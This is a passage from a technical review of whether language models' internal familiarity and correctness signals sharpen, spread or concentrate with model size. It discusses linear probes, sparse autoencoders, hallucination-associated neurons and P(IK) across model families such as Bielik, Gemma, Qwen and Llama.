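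The same measures did increase on a harder comparison, obscure athletes against invented ones, with AUROCs of 0.70, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.81. The models know almost nothing about either group, so the result may reflect traces of knowledge about the obscure athletes or something unnatural about the invented names.

The largest increase also comes between the 4.5B and 7B models, where the tokenizer changes. The number of tokens in a name barely distinguishes these two groups with the smaller models' tokenizer (an AUROC of 0.515), but does so better with the larger models' tokenizer (0.638). Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from how the models split names. The 95% intervals are also wide, from 0.59 to 0.81 for the smallest model and from 0.70 to 0.90 for the largest.

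Separation improves more clearly with size in the model's provisional predictions. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the state in an earlier layer, which gives the probabilities the model would assign to the next token if its computation stopped there. Brzezinka measured the entropy of these probabilities at the end of the prompt. This entropy separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.72 in the 1.5B model, 0.94 in the 4.5B model and about 0.98 in the two largest, so $d'$ rose from about 0.8 to about 3. The largest increase was between the 1.5B and 4.5B models, and the tokenizer cannot explain it because both models use the same one.

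The best layer was also earlier in the three larger models, between 38% and 68% of the way through the network. In the 1.5B model it was the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's actual output. The linear probe was nearly perfect even at 1.5B, so that model already distinguished famous from invented athletes. The larger models differ in how strongly this distinction shows up in their predictions before the final layers. Other measures did not follow this pattern. The entropy of the attention weights, for instance, gave AUROCs of 0.88, 0.99, 0.84 and 0.93.

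### Does a probe for one domain work on another?

A familiarity signal is more useful if the same direction works for athletes, writers and cities. To test whether it does, Brzezinka trained probes on one domain and applied them to another. The average AUROC over all such pairs was 0.987 in the 1.5B model, then 0.959, 0.919 and 0.931 in the larger ones.

Most of this decline comes from the wording of the prompts. Probes trained on one of the three groups of people and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.998 at every model size. The weak results all involved cities, for which the prompt asked "What is…?" instead of "Who is…?". In the 11B model, a probe trained on cities reached only 0.652 on musicians. Brzezinka then asked "What do you know about…?" about both cities and writers. With this shared wording, probes trained on writers separated famous from invented cities with an AUROC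 of at least 0.999 in every model.

Probes trained on cities still did worse on writers in the larger models, with AUROCs of 0.978, 0.918, 0.825 and 0.816, even though separation within each domain stayed almost perfect. Brzezinka suspects that the states for cities vary less, so a probe fitted to them learns a direction specific to cities.

### Familiar athletes, wrong answers

The number of famous athletes the models describe correctly in all five attempts rises from 0 of 42 at 1.5B to 19 at 11B, but the probe that separates famous from invented names works about equally well at every size. Brzezinka also tested whether a probe could tell which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. The result depends on how many of the five attempts must be right for an athlete to count as correctly described. The table uses the more lenient of the two grading rules and gives the probe's AUROC,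 followed by the numbers of athletes described wrongly and correctly. It leaves out cases with fewer than eight athletes in either group.

| Attempts that must be right | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | – | 0.76 (26/16) | 0.71 (18/24) | 0.93 (9/33) |
| At least four | 0.82 (31/11) | 0.81 (17/25) | 0.90 (12/30) | – |
| At least three | 0.58 (23/19) | – | 0.77 (8/34) | – |

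The largest model's AUROC of 0.93 is weak evidence that separation improves with size, because it is based on only nine wrongly described athletes. In the 1.5B model, requiring three correct attempts instead of four lowers the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.58, a bigger change than any between model sizes in the table. Chance could also explain several of these values. After one random shuffle of the labels for each case, the best layer reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.82, and three of the eight results in the table are lower than the AUROC from their own shuffle. Brzezinka treats the 11B result as suggestive and the rest as inconsistent.

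### A control on models that know less about Poland

All four Bielik models had extensive training in Polish, so Brzezinka ran the same prompts on two of Google's Gemma-4 models, E4B and 12B, which have no special focus on Polish. Their scores were lower, which left room for an increase.

The probe's average AUROC over the four domains rose from 0.85 in E4B to 0.91 in 12B for famous against invented names. For famous against obscure names, it was 0.94 in both models. The lowest scores were for athletes and musicians, who are known mainly in Poland. The Gemma-4 models fully described only 3 and 7 of the 42 famous athletes.

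A fixed list introduces this bias because some names labelled "famous" are unfamiliar to Gemma-4, particularly to the smaller model. The rise from 0.85 to 0.91 may mean that the 12B model has learned about more of these people, rather than that it separates known from unknown names more sharply. There was no rise for obscure names, which Brzezinka considers the better test for this family, so that result doesn't support the idea of a sharper signal.

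### Familiarity by degrees

Testing whether larger models distinguish finer degrees of familiarity requires names between the very famous and the completely unknown. Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used 1,200 real Polish entities, split into ten equal groups by Polish Wikipedia page views, plus 240 invented ones. For each of 12 models, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the three most popular groups from the invented names. The probe's ranking of the real entities was then compared with their page-view ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

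| Family | Training in Polish | Model sizes | Correlation with popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Central focus | 1.5B, 4.5B, 7B, 11B | 0.35, 0.43, 0.44, 0.57 |
| PLLuM | Added to existing models | 4B, 8B, 12B | 0.29, 0.36, 0.28 |
| Gemma-4 | No special focus | E4B, 12B | 0.09, 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | No special focus | 1.7B, 4B, 14B | 0.08, 0.00, 0.11 |

In Bielik, the correlation rises with each increase in model size. This is the best evidence that familiarity becomes more finely graded with size, but the trend depends on the model family and the measure. In Qwen3, the correlation stays near zero even though the largest model has eight times as many parameters as the smallest. Even in Bielik, the correlations for measures of how activity is spread over neurons do not rise steadily (0.37, 0.43, 0.41 and 0.38).

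The PLLuM models were made by further training Llama 3.1 8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo on Polish text, so comparing them with the originals shows the effect of training at a fixed size. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.10 to 0.28 for Mistral NeMo. These gains of about 0.17 are close to the 0.22 difference between the smallest and largest Bielik models.

Qwen3 and Gemma-4 may still have a familiarity signal despite their near-zero correlations. On a separate test of real against invented names, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen3-14B and 0.87 for Gemma-4-12B, compared with 0.93 for Bielik 11B. Part of this comes from spelling, because a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79. But if a model has learned little about any of these entities, its familiarity with them varies little. Qwen3-14B described even the most popular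 group correctly only 16% of the time, whereas Bielik 11B's rate rose from 6% in the least popular group to 68% in the most popular.

Size may still matter for a model trained on enough of the relevant text, since extra parameters let it retain more of that text. The Bielik results fit this idea, but the Bielik models also differ in depth, tokenizer and how developers produced them. With only four model families, the comparison is stronger evidence that training data matters a lot than that size doesn't matter.

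### Labels made afresh for each model

Two other studies label individual facts separately for each model, so they test whether a model can recall, for example, a film's director, not just whether it knows the film.

Tamoyan and colleagues used four Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is" and checked how it ranked the tokens of the correct answer. A fact counted as known if more of these tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true. This standard is loose, because a correct token ranked 400th still counts towards "known". They then tested whether probes could predict the label from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt.

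| | 70M | 1.4B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.551 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.846 |
| Accuracy of the probe | 82.2% | 83.1% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the commoner label | 82.2% | 80.3% | 74.6% | 67.4% |
| Gain of the probe, in percentage points | 0.0 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 12.0 |

The gain in the last row increases with size because larger models know more of the facts. This makes the two labels more evenly balanced, so the baseline of always choosing the more common one is less accurate. Tamoyan and colleagues plot the gain and interpret its increase as a sign that larger models develop more robust representations, but the probe's accuracy is lowest in the largest model.

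The AUROC does not depend on this balance. It rises sharply from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and then stays level. It is also almost the same in Gemma 2 2B (0.896) and 9B (0.903). This supports another of their conclusions, that a model needs some minimum size to carry the signal but the signal does not keep strengthening in proportion to size.

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, report that known and unknown facts separated less well in the larger models they tested. They wrote questions in Arabic and English about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and sampled eight answers to each question from every model. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were right. The probe used 5,000 questions per model, half of them known and half with no correct answer in eight attempts. The best layer's AUROC was 0.953 in Llama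 3.1 8B, 0.923 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 in Gemma-4-31B, compared with at most 0.58 for question length and 0.60 for popularity.

Aijaz and colleagues suggest that what a larger model knows is harder to read from its state with a linear probe. Another possible explanation is that the set of facts labeled as known changes with model size. The share of Arabic facts that count as known rises from 6.5% in the 12B model to 12.9% in the 31B model. Judging by the overlap between the two sets, more than half of the 31B model's known Arabic facts are ones that the 12B model does not reliably know. If the 31B model has learned these facts less firmly, they will lower the average score of its known group, as the moderately famous entities did in the example with 100 names.

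The unknown facts change less. Of the facts unknown to the 31B model, 98% are also unknown to the 12B model, as one would expect if the larger model's knowledge mostly adds to the smaller one's.

The drop from 0.923 to 0.890 is also small compared with the effect of matching known and unknown questions by length, which lowered the 31B model's AUROC to 0.831 in Aijaz and colleagues' work. The Llama figure comes from another model family, so only two of the three results compare sizes within the same family. Probing both Gemma-4 models on facts that both know and facts that neither knows would show whether the signal itself weakens.

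### The Gemma 3 family as a possible test

Since late 2025, researchers have been able to compare familiarity latents across several sizes of one model family. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. One team made all of these SAEs, unlike the SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama.

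As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of entity familiarity across these five sizes. The nearest study, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), looks for latents related to errors on multiple-choice questions in the 1B and 4B models. It uses two layers per model, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at each layer. A study of familiarity would need a linear probe alongside the SAEs. It would also need names that range from famous to obscure, because most of the five models would probably reach the maximum score with the famous and invented names that Brzezinka used.

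## Does the signal become more concentrated or more spread out as models grow?

Researchers have measured the spread of knowledge signals across model sizes only piecemeal, and the results conflict. One difficulty is that a signal can be spread over neurons, dimensions, layers or SAE latents, and it can be concentrated in one sense but not another. Larger models seem to depend less on single neurons, at least for the few features tested. Some also have more directions along which an intervention can flip a true-or-false judgement. The share of neurons linked to hallucination rises with size in one model family and falls in two others.

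### Four meanings of "distributed"

Suppose a state has four coordinates, and known and unknown entities differ on average by (1, 1, 1, 1). The signal is one-dimensional because it lies along a single direction, but it is spread equally across all four coordinates. If the difference were (2, 0, 0, 0), the signal would be just as strong but confined to one coordinate.

Whether a signal is concentrated in a few coordinates or spread across many means little in the residual stream. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) that the architecture doesn't favour any set of axes there, and rotating the axes can turn a concentrated signal into a spread-out one. In MLP layers, a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to have its own meaning. A claim that a few units carry a signal is therefore more informative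 when the units are MLP neurons than when they are residual-stream coordinates.

A signal takes up several dimensions if different cases shift the model's internal state in different directions. For example, unknown athletes might shift it one way and unknown cities another.

Probing can easily make a signal look more spread out across layers than it is. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a signal added in layer 10 remains in later layers unless something cancels it. Probes that work in twenty layers may therefore all be detecting one layer's contribution.

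Spread over SAE latents depends on the model and also on the dictionary that researchers train for it.

### One strong neuron or 400 weak ones

A probe's accuracy does not show how many neurons carry a signal. If the neurons vary independently of each other within each group, the best linear probe combines their separations as follows:

$$d'_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i'^{\,2}}$$

A probe on one neuron with a $d'$ of 2 has an AUROC of 0.921. A probe on 400 independent neurons with a $d'$ of 0.1 each has the same AUROC, because $\sqrt{400 \times 0.01} = 2$. Removing one neuron reduces the first probe to chance but lowers the second probe's AUROC by less than 0.001.

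In a third possible case, 400 neurons all carry the same signal with the same noise. Combining them adds no information, so the total $d'$ stays at 2 and any one neuron works as well as all 400. The table compares AUROCs for the three cases, with 399 uninformative neurons added to the first.

| | Best neuron alone | 100 random neurons | All 400 | All except the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong neuron | 0.921 | 0.61 on average | 0.921 | 0.500 |
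| 400 independent weak neurons | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 400 copies | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

Comparing the most predictive neurons with random ones tests how concentrated the signal is. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, made this comparison in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked medical questions and read MLP activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered. The neurons that best predicted a hallucinated answer outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50. With about 300 neurons, a few percent of a layer, random sets did just as well.

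In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on 500 randomly chosen neurons reached an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.815 for a probe on the whole layer. The whole-layer probe probably does worse because having more inputs lets it fit more chance patterns in its training data. These results suggest that many neurons carry largely the same information. But the four models are almost the same size, so comparing them doesn't show whether the signal becomes more concentrated or more spread out as models grow.

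### One direction or several?

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) examined the dimensions of the signal in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave the models factual and hallucinated texts from three datasets, one of questions and two of dialogues, and read the residual stream at the last token. They compared several ways of separating the factual texts from the hallucinated ones.

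| What the classifier uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The difference between the group averages | 0.834 |
| That direction and four others | 0.891 |
| The full state, with regularised logistic regression | 0.952 |
| The full state without the difference of averages | 0.499 |

It would be natural to conclude that one direction carries most of the signal and many others carry the rest. But a linear probe always reads a single direction, including the probe that scored 0.952. It reads a better one because it also corrects for noise. Suppose a state has two coordinates, $(s+n,\ n)$, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ is noise. The group averages differ only in the first coordinate, but subtracting the second recovers $s$ exactly. In general, if both groups vary in the same way, the best direction is

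$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the averages and $\Sigma$ describes how the coordinates vary together within a group. When Lee and colleagues used a stabilised estimate of $\Sigma$, the AUROC rose to 0.920, which closed about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

The drop to chance after removing $\delta$ is also weaker evidence than it looks. Removing this direction gives both groups the same average, and a logistic regression trained on groups with equal averages gives its inputs zero weight. It would therefore drop to chance even if the groups still differed in a non-linear way. A more informative test used a small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries. Its AUROC on the full state differed from the linear probe's by at most 0.002, so on these datasets the linear probe separates the groups about as well as the network does.

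The direction is also specific to the kind of text. Lee and colleagues split the question dataset into two halves with different topics and compared the directions found in each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different datasets had an average similarity of only 0.12. One direction may be nearly enough to capture the signal within each dataset, but capturing it in all three takes several.

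In the same study, about 5% of the residual stream coordinates, which Lee and colleagues call neurons, recovered 98.3% of the full probe's AUROC. Guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5, so it is fairer to compare gains over chance, and the share is then about 96%. A random set of 100 coordinates recovered 76% of the full probe's gain. When Lee and colleagues repeated the selection on five versions of the training data, only 4 of the top 20 coordinates appeared every time. These results show redundancy among residual stream coordinates but give little evidence about MLP neurons.

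These models read supplied texts, and the geometry may differ when a model makes its own errors. In a small test on the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, the direction found on supplied texts did no better than guessing on the model's own answers (AUROC 0.477). It was almost perpendicular to the direction found on those answers.

### Accuracy across 25 models

Lee and colleagues then trained full probes on 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the best layer's AUROC, averaged over the three datasets, for the chat models in families with more than one size.

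| Family | AUROC by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.900 (0.5B), 0.931 (1.5B), 0.956 (7B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.934 (1.5B), 0.938 (3B), 0.954 (7B), 0.966 (14B), 0.965 (32B) |
| Qwen3 | 0.900 (0.6B), 0.925 (1.7B), 0.948 (4B), 0.958 (8B), 0.964 (14B) |
| Llama 2 | 0.949 (7B), 0.954 (13B), 0.965 (70B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.959 (8B), 0.971 (70B) |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.919 (1B), 0.946 (3B) |

Separation clearly improves with size, especially below about 7 billion parameters. In Qwen3, $d'$ rises from about 1.8 to 2.5. Some individual datasets are exceptions. On one of the dialogue sets, for instance, Llama 3.1's score falls from 0.970 at 8B to 0.965 at 70B.

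Lee and colleagues interpret the trend as a sign that the single-direction structure becomes more prominent in larger models. Their comparison across sizes doesn't test this, because it includes only the accuracy of full probes. A full probe could improve because the groups move apart along one direction, because more directions become useful or because noise decreases. They used only the three models of about 7 billion parameters to measure the one-direction score, the effect of removing that direction and the number of coordinates needed.

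### More directions in larger models

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, compared the number of dimensions at several model sizes. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They then searched for sets of one to five perpendicular directions that control the answer, both individually and when mixed. To test this, they removed a mixture from the model's state while it judged true statements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

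| Directions in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |

A single direction can flip the answer in every model, but only the larger models have five directions that work well together. This is the most direct evidence that a truth-related signal takes up more dimensions as models grow. It comes from models judging statements supplied to them, so it may not apply to entity familiarity.

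The search method could also produce part of the effect. It optimises directions until they flip a two-way answer, and a wider residual stream has more room for such directions, whether or not the model normally uses them. The figures for Qwen2.5 3B fall and then rise, which suggests the search doesn't always find the best set.

### A similar band of layers at each size

The spread over layers changes less with size, at least relative to a model's depth. For Qwen2.5 7B, Lee and colleagues found that the five best layers for the question dataset were layers 17 to 21, each with an AUROC above 0.93. Averaging the predictions of five layers raised the AUROC over all models and datasets by only 0.002 compared with the best single layer. We would expect such a small gain if neighbouring layers carry mostly the same information.

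Yu and colleagues found that interventions on true-or-false judgements work best between 60% and 75% of the way through the network, in both the smaller and larger models they tested. Entity familiarity is readable over a much wider range. In all four Bielik models, Brzezinka's probe was close to its best performance from about 20% of the way through the network to the end. That range covers about 26 layers in the 1.5B model and 48 in the 4.5B model, so the signal occupies more layers in the larger model but the same share of the network.

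### How features change from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

The idea that larger models might use fewer neurons per feature goes back to Gurnee and colleagues. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using over 100 features such as the language of a text, the tense of a verb or a person's occupation. Their linear probes could use at most $k$ neurons in a layer, whereas a normal probe may use all of them. They reduced $k$ from 256 to 1 to see how well the probes could still detect each feature from a few neurons.

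On average, larger models needed fewer neurons, but the trend varied by feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while those for parts of speech and compound words barely changed. Some of the simplest features were most concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest two opposing processes. A larger model can give a rare feature its own neuron, which concentrates the signal. It can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, where a smaller model has one neuron for words in capital letters, a larger one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons, so the feature seems more spread out.

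Even when a large model has a dedicated neuron, the model may hardly depend on it. Setting a neuron for French text to zero raised prediction error on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of independently trained models on the same text and looked for matching neurons. Two neurons matched if each was the one in its model whose activations correlated most strongly with the other's. The number of matches grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match is about a fifth as large. Untrained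 models had few matches and showed no such trend.

The matching neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest continued to respond to mixtures of features. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for a limited number of neurons, in which the features that most improve prediction get their own neurons and the growing number of less useful features share the rest. A familiarity signal could fall into either group, so we can't tell from the general trend whether it becomes more concentrated or more spread out.

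### Hallucination-associated neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that indicate a model is making up its answer. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. They then measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the answer itself. For neuron $j$ at token $t$, this is

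$$\frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert},$$

the size of the neuron's own output divided by the size of the whole MLP's output.

A logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights then set most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons. The table gives accuracy on single answers to trivia questions, half of them hallucinated.

| Model | H-neurons per million neurons | Accuracy with H-neurons | Accuracy with as many random neurons |
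|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 350 | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10 | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 180 | 83.6% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 82.7% | 68.4% |

The share of H-neurons falls sharply with model size in Mistral, falls slightly in Llama and rises in Gemma. The number of H-neurons can grow even when their share falls. The larger Llama has roughly five times as many neurons as the smaller one and half the share of H-neurons, so it has about two and a half times as many H-neurons.

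The shares are also not measured on the same scale, because Gao and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each model to balance detection against the damage done by switching off the selected neurons. A stronger penalty leaves fewer neurons, so the share depends partly on how strong a penalty they chose.

A repetition on one of the same models shows how much the method matters. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, used a fixed penalty and labelled whole responses. They found only 11 to 26 H-neurons per million in Gemma 3 4B, depending on the dataset, where Gao and colleagues had found 100. This difference, a factor of about four to nine, is larger than the difference between the two Gemma models in Gao and colleagues' study, whose counts differ by less than a factor of two.

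It is also uncertain which neurons carry the signal. When several neurons carry the same information, the penalty tends to make the probe keep one almost arbitrarily and discard the others. In the tests by Cavus and colleagues, 19 of 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. Resampling the training data changed much of the selection. A probe with a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, ranked at most a quarter of the selected neurons among its top choices.

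The selected neurons still predict hallucinations well, and just nine of them reached an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia questions. But switching them off lowered answer accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. If the selected neurons mainly caused false answers, one would expect accuracy to rise.

H-neurons also depend on the subject. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six kinds of questions, including law, finance and computer code. Classifiers based on H-neurons had an AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on a different one.

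Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of H-neurons by factors of up to 3 and measured how often models accepted false premises, misleading context, mistaken objections or harmful instructions. As the factor increased, this behaviour rose faster on average in the three smaller models (a slope of about 3.0) than in the three larger ones (about 2.4). This fits the idea that larger models depend less on a small set of neurons, as with the French neuron in Pythia. But the share of neurons amplified differed from model to model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

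### Attention heads in the Bielik models

The most direct data on how spread out the entity familiarity signal is at several model sizes come from attention heads. For each head in the four Bielik models, Brzezinka measured how evenly the head distributed its attention at the end of the prompt, and how well this measure separated famous from invented names. Brzezinka then ranked the heads separately for athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

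| | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 384 | 960 | 1,280 | 1,600 |
| Average rank correlation between domains | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

At every size, only one or two heads ranked in the top 20 for all four domains. This is still far more than chance would produce, since random rankings of 384 heads would share an average of 0.003 heads in their top 20s. Brzezinka concludes that the signal is spread over many heads, and that these heads overlap only partly between domains.

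The rising correlation means that heads useful for one domain are more likely to be useful for another in larger models. It doesn't show that the signal becomes more concentrated, because the correlation could rise whether every head became equally useful for all four domains or a small group of heads came to carry most of the signal. Most of the increase comes between the two smallest models.

In the 11B model, a single head in layer 31 separated famous from invented names with an average AUROC of 0.986, but the information is also available in many other places. Brzezinka points out that a small circuit could still cause this pattern. If a few heads detect that a name is unfamiliar, their output can change the attention of many later heads, which then all correlate with familiarity.

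### Why sparse autoencoders are hard to compare

The number of SAE latents that carry a signal depends on the size of the dictionary, which complicates using that count to measure concentration. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same model, including eight for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated something already there.

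Larger dictionaries contained both kinds. Some latents split. For example, one for base64 text (binary data written as ordinary characters) became three, including one for letters and one for digits. Other latents combined. A small dictionary might have separate latents for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a latent for "blue square", which reconstructs the same state with one active latent instead of two. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct.

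Splitting could easily create a false effect of model size in tests of entity familiarity. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent that is active on 60% of unknown entities of each type (players, films, cities and songs) and never on known ones. In a larger dictionary, it splits into four latents, one for each type. Ferrando and colleagues rank latents by their worst score over the four types. The original latent scores 0.6, but each of the new ones scores 0 because it is never active on the other three types. The signal would seem less general even though the model has not changed.

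*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) illustrates the problem in real dictionaries. Latents that respond to only one token make up 0.47% of a layer's latents in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B, which suggests a decline with size. But in Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs come from another project, the share is close to zero. The model, tokenizer, training data and SAEs all differ between the two families, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

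Neurons are a useful check because they are already part of the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares them with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate what an MLP computes. On eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, probes limited to a few units did at least as well with neurons as with transcoder features. But neurons were much worse at representing specific word pairs. A transcoder feature matched the intended pair in 75.6% of cases, and a neuron in almost none.

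Architecture affects this result too. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its MLP neurons. Its neurons matched word pairs in 20.1% of cases, far more often than neurons in models that use every neuron for every token. If only the larger models in a comparison are mixtures of experts, a signal may look more concentrated in them because of architecture alone.

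## Do larger models better anticipate whether their answer will be right?

A model's internal state at the end of a question partly predicts whether its answer will be right. This prediction is barely better than guessing in the smallest models and improves with size up to about one billion parameters. Above 7 billion, larger models have an advantage on only some tests. The layer used, the type of question and post-training often matter as much as size.

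### Knowing the player and knowing the birth year

A model's entity-familiarity signal marks LeBron James as known whether the question is about his birth year or his first coach. Predicting whether the answer will be right requires a signal specific to the fact in question, such as the uncertainty latent that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2B.

Familiarity alone can still produce a good score. Suppose a small model gets 200 questions, each about a different person, and recognises half of the people. It correctly answers 70 of the 100 questions about familiar people and 10 of the 100 about unfamiliar ones. A signal that registers only whether the person is familiar predicts right answers with an AUROC of 0.81, counting ties as half. Suppose a larger model recognises all 200 people and answers 160 of the questions correctly. The familiarity signal has the same value for every question,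 so its AUROC is 0.5. The larger model needs a better signal for individual facts to match the smaller model's score.

### P(IK), an early test at four sizes

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Each model answered every trivia question 30 times, with some randomness in the sampling. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which taught the model to predict about 0.67 for such a question. The prediction comes from an extra output, called a value head, at the last token of the question.

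The 52B model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Kadavath and colleagues then applied the trivia-trained predictors to arithmetic, Python programming and guessing the missing last word of a passage. AUROC generally rose with model size on all three tasks, and the 52B model reached 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on programming and 0.606 on missing words. It reached 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that they gave only to this model.

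This comparison isolates the effect of size better than most, because the four models had similar designs and were all trained on 850 billion tokens of text. But training the value head also changed the rest of the model. P(IK) therefore measures how well a model can learn to predict its own success, which may overstate how much information about that success its original activations contained. Larger models also tend to be better at learning new tasks.

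P(IK) depends on whether a particular fact is available. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the 52B model gave 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, even though the model had been trained to predict P(IK) only from questions without accompanying articles.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

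A predictor can also score well by learning which questions are hard for any model. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12B models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore partly reflects each model's own knowledge, but the differences are small.

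In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly from another model's internal state on the same question. For two of the three models, these probes did about as well on factual questions as probes trained on the model's own state. One reason is that any two of the models are both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. On questions where only one was right, probes on a model's own state did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

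The overall pattern held when Ashuach and colleagues added a 32B model, but that model predicted other models' success better because its representations were richer. A probe on a larger model can therefore score higher because the model represents the question better, even if the model's internal state reveals no more about what it knows.

### Six models from 7 to 70 billion parameters

The main study of unmodified models is by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (September 2025). They trained their difference-of-means probe on TriviaQA and applied it to GSM8K and to questions about notable people's birth years, which country a city is in, Olympic gold medals and simple arithmetic. The table gives the probe's AUROC for predicting whether the model's answer will be right.

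| | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
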